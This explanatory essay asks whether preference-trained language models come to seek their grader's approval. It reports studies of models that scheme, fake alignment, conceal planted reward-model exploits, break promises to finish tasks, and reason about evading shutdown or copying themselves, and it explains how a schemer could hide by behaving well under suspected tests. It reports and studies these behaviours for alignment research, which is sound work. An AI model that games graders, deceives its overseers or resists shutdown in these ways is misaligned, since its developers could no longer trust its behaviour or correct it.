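Human preferences have the lowest weight, but they alone determine which career advice earns more reward. The safety grade has no effect there, despite having the highest weight, because every typical answer is safe. On the maths problem, human preferences mainly affect which of several equally correct answers earns more reward, perhaps favouring the clearer explanation.

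Human ratings therefore set more of the objective for some requests than for others. Their share has probably fallen furthest in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the result. For advice, conversation and writing, a developer still has to get the reward from people's preferences or from a model's reading of what people wrote down. A rubric could also replace human ratings for the career prompt, and the outcome would then depend on whether the rubric's writer had thought to include kindness.

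## Does the trained model itself want approval?

Training on ratings makes behaviour that earns approval more common, whatever the motive for it. A waiter may be friendly for the tips, out of habit, or because he likes people, and on an ordinary evening his customers can't tell which. Similarly, a language model's answers may please raters without ordinarily showing whether the model wants approval.

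Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call a pattern of computation a motivation towards X if it favours actions it expects to lead to X. They use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim that a network contains anything like a human desire. In this sense, whether or not it has feelings, a model wants approval if it gives the career advice it expects raters to like and would change that advice if it came to expect them to have different tastes.

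### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In standard RLHF, the policy doesn't see its reward, which only affects how the algorithm changes the parameters afterwards. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of this kind, the rule is

change in parameters = step size × advantage × gradient of log p(response)

The gradient is the direction that makes the response more likely. The advantage sets how far the parameters move, and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. When a list of career ideas scores well, the update strengthens whatever computations helped produce it. These might include a tendency to be specific, an estimate of what would help a tired employee, or an estimate of what raters like, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

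Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes a model's dispositions but does not normally become the model's goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In his example, such an agent would take the reward and skip the pizza. An assistant would meet this condition if it chose career advice that scores well but doesn't help, even when it could give helpful advice that scores badly. Turner limits the argument to algorithms like PPO and REINFORCE.

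On this view, sycophancy is weak evidence that a model wants approval. The 2023 assistants that abandoned correct answers when a user objected may simply have learned to give way. Cheating on tests is also ambiguous evidence, since a coding model that always skips the difficult tests may have learned that one trick without any concept of reward.

But Turner's point about the update rule shows only that reward need not become a goal. A language model has usually read about raters and reward models before RLHF begins, so it may be able to estimate which answers they would score highly. If that estimate improves its answers on many prompts, the update rule will strengthen it along with everything else that helped. A training algorithm that does no planning can also produce a network that plans, so PPO's simplicity doesn't settle what a PPO-trained model pursues.

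### Four models that give the same answer

Mallen and Shlegeris predict motivations by asking how far the behaviour each one produces would lead training to strengthen it. They work through an imagined coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, and find that very different motivations could earn the maximum. Applied to the career prompt, their approach suggests at least four models that might all write the same five specific ideas:

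- A bundle of habits has learned to be specific, sound warm and stop at five. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a mixture a kludge.
- An approval-seeker works out what the rater or reward model will score highly, and writes that.
- A helper works out what would be good for the user. This is roughly what developers hope for.
- A schemer has an aim that lies beyond the episode, such as gaining influence after release. It writes a high-scoring answer so that training leaves its aim alone and the developer releases it. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019, and Carlsmith examined it at length in 2023.

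RLHF's objective can't distinguish these models if they behave alike. Both the average reward and the KL penalty depend only on the probability the policy gives to each response. Two models with the same probabilities on every training prompt therefore score the same on this objective, however they arrive at their answers, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't distinguish them.

Rewarding each response on its own doesn't rule out a schemer either. It removes any credit for what happens later, but a schemer treats each high score as a means to its later aim, so it can still earn full reward on every response. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly argue that rewarding an AI's steps instead of their outcomes weakens some dangerous motivations but doesn't change how strongly training selects for schemers.

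Raters' mistakes do distinguish the models, but they reward the wrong ones. If raters prefer an answer that endorses the brain myth, the approval-seeker and the schemer will endorse it and the helper will lose reward. A bundle of habits can match the higher score by adding the habit of endorsing the myth. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists both outcomes for an imagined future system, which might want a high score or might want things that only correlated with high scores in training.

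To separate all four, a test has to change what the model expects from its grader (whatever scores it). Suppose a user has no savings, plans to resign tomorrow, and asks for an opinion, and the model believes its grader gives top marks for praising bold plans.

| Situation | Habits | Approval-seeker | Helper | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training as usual | Usual advice | Praise | Warning | Praise |
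| Developer will remove the praising habit before release | Usual advice | Praise | Warning | Warning |
| No score and no further training | Usual advice | Unclear | Warning | Whatever serves its aim |

The middle row is an example of what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", in which the developer credibly offers a high reward for bad behaviour. They expect a reward-seeker to accept, even though it knows that developers will then try to remove the tendency. A model that wants influence after release has a reason to refuse, to avoid detection.

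An approval-seeker's behaviour in the last row is unclear because there is no approval to seek. Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably act as if it might still be in training. The schemer's entry applies only if the schemer believes nobody is watching. If it suspects a trap, it will give the warning there too, so only its praise during ordinary training will distinguish it from the helper.

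### Which motivation would training favour?

When several motivations score equally well, which one the model ends up with depends on what a network learns most easily. Mallen and Shlegeris collect arguments on several sides and treat none as decisive.

Habits can fail on unfamiliar tasks. A model that can work out what a new grader rewards will score better on them, so varied training should favour general motives over a collection of narrow ones. This argument seems weaker for the RLHF of 2022 than for later training on many kinds of task. InstructGPT's final stage used a single reward model, so a fixed set of habits might have earned most of the reward. Mallen and Shlegeris allow that training with only a few reward functions might require only a few motives.

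One argument for expecting schemers is that a great many long-term aims would lead a model to behave well in training. A commenter on the post objects that counting aims proves nothing without an account of which networks training tends to find. Another argument against schemers is that they have to do extra reasoning to get from their aims to a good answer. A schemer that only ever has occasion to earn reward might also gradually lose its original aim and become a plain reward-seeker.

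Factors other than reward push a model towards wanting to help rather than wanting approval. Models learn from human writing what a helpful person is like, and developers add written descriptions of the character they want. Mallen and Shlegeris think that much of current models' behaviour still comes from pretraining, and that many models finish reinforcement learning without ever trying the tricks that would have brought more reward.

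Another commenter doubts that the categories matter much, because each kind of model could behave well or badly after release. An approval-seeker might keep behaving well under continued oversight, and a schemer might be protecting good values. The reply is that schemers are still far more dangerous, and that even a schemer with good values would resist correction.

A more basic objection is that the approach leaves out reflection, in which a model reasons about its own aims and revises them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), accepts this and allows that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. If so, knowing exactly what raters rewarded would still leave much uncertainty about whether the trained model wants approval.

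### Planting the motive

Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to seek approval. They used documents to train it to hold beliefs about what reward models prefer. They also trained it to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. The model went on to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues later adapted the document-training method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

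A network can therefore learn something closer to "satisfy the reward model" than to a list of separate tricks. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary ratings produce such a network, because the researchers made this one deliberately.

It also suggests how hard the motive is to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that separate teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model without knowing what had been planted. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. A developer auditing its own assistant would have the data, but ordinary preference data contain no documents about reward model biases, so searching them would probably reveal less.

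### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the motive in models that nobody had deliberately trained to have it. They measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, which is similar to the resignation test above.

The researchers started with harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with an ordinary loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They trained one copy of a model to predict thousands of generated memos, articles and transcripts from a fictional world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on text in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

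The documents described preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the model couldn't simply imitate what it had read. The researchers used documents rather than putting the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. When they tried one with GPT-5.5, in one case it decided that the contrast between grader and user was a test and sided with the user.

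Describing the grader's tastes alone would not have been enough. A helper that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Setting the two preferences against each other removes this explanation. The measure is

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants it) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

where the rate is how often the behaviour appears and logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

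To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

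They then tested four checkpoints from an OpenAI run that trained o3's capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the grader was set against the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed little when two of these alternatives were set against each other without the grader, so later checkpoints had not just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general.

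Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
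| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Reading that the grader valued completion barely changed that rate, while reading that the grader valued honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. One natural reading is that the model had already assumed its grader cared only about the finished task.

Training a model to cheat on coding tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. With comprehensions, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

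A comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' summary of their own work, quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of being graded, mostly in certain coding environments. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model's reward fell, but the main effect was on habits of style and presentation. Anthropic saw no serious increase in bad behaviour, although one might expect an increase if the model had been behaving well only because it thought it was being graded.

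None of this measures the effect of human ratings. In the o3 experiments, the documents described an automatic grader of code, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes mainly caused what they found. They also think that a single model might rely on habits that please users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its coding exercises. The results make it more plausible that training can lead a model to pursue a grader's approval, but an automatic code grader is very different from a person choosing between two pieces of career advice.

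The same method could test the effect of human ratings more directly. One set of documents might describe raters who reward praise and users who want blunt criticism, and another set might describe the reverse. A developer could take copies of an assistant from before and after a training stage that used only human comparisons, train copies from each point on each set, and ask them all to comment on a weak poem. If the comments favoured the raters' preferences over the users' more strongly after that stage than before it, the ratings would be the likely cause. When a reader asked whether the method could measure sycophancy, one of the researchers thought it could but said the team had barely explored other uses.

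### Aims beyond the episode

An approval-seeker that cares only about its current score has no reason to think about what training will do to later models. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that sometimes does. In some transcripts of standard behavioural tests, the model reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and so make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to provoke this reasoning.

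The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry more about its ability to reason this way than about these examples, because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. They say the model reasons this way occasionally, and their examples show that it does, but not how much of its behaviour depends on this reasoning.

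Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had seen such reasoning in its own models by the end of training for capabilities, and found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. The guess is reasonable because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained its model by reinforcement learning on assigned tasks in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces. That training is very different from choosing the kinder of two answers, so the finding gives little reason to blame human ratings.

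Even when a model writes such reasoning down, its motive can be hard to identify. Suppose a model in training believes that one answer is right and that its grader expects another. It reasons that giving the expected answer would prevent training from weakening its honesty. It then seems to dismiss this reasoning, but gives the expected answer anyway.

If the model acted on its reasoning, it gave an answer it thought was wrong in order to stay honest, so even a good value could lead a model to use a schemer's tactics. But the expected answer would presumably also earn more reward, so approval-seeking or habit would explain the choice equally well.

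A model with aims beyond the episode might also favour things that are useful for almost any long-term goal, such as avoiding shutdown. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested for this in 16 published checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. They gave each checkpoint the same 76 tasks, and GPT-4o judged whether each response contained reasoning in favour of actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself or pretending to be aligned.

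| Checkpoint | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After demonstrations | 25% |
| After preference training with DPO | 38% |
| Training on checkable answers, step 200 | 46% |
| Training on checkable answers, step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

DPO is the stage most like RLHF. After it, the model began to show such reasoning on 18 tasks and stopped on 8. If DPO had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 8% of the time, so the rise may be chance. The fall from the demonstration stage to the final model is more convincing. The model stopped showing such reasoning on 13 tasks and began on 3, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The peak at step 200 is probably exaggerated, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements.

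The level is also uncertain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, as models trained on checkable answers often do, the judges may have seen fewer of their conclusions.

The results count against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more talk of self-preservation. They are weaker evidence about the model's goals, since a model can argue for avoiding shutdown because the task invites it to, and a scheming model would have reason to leave that argument out. Even if the rise after DPO is real, it can't be attributed to human taste, because DPO needs only pairs of responses in which one is labeled better, and a language model can supply those as easily as a person can.
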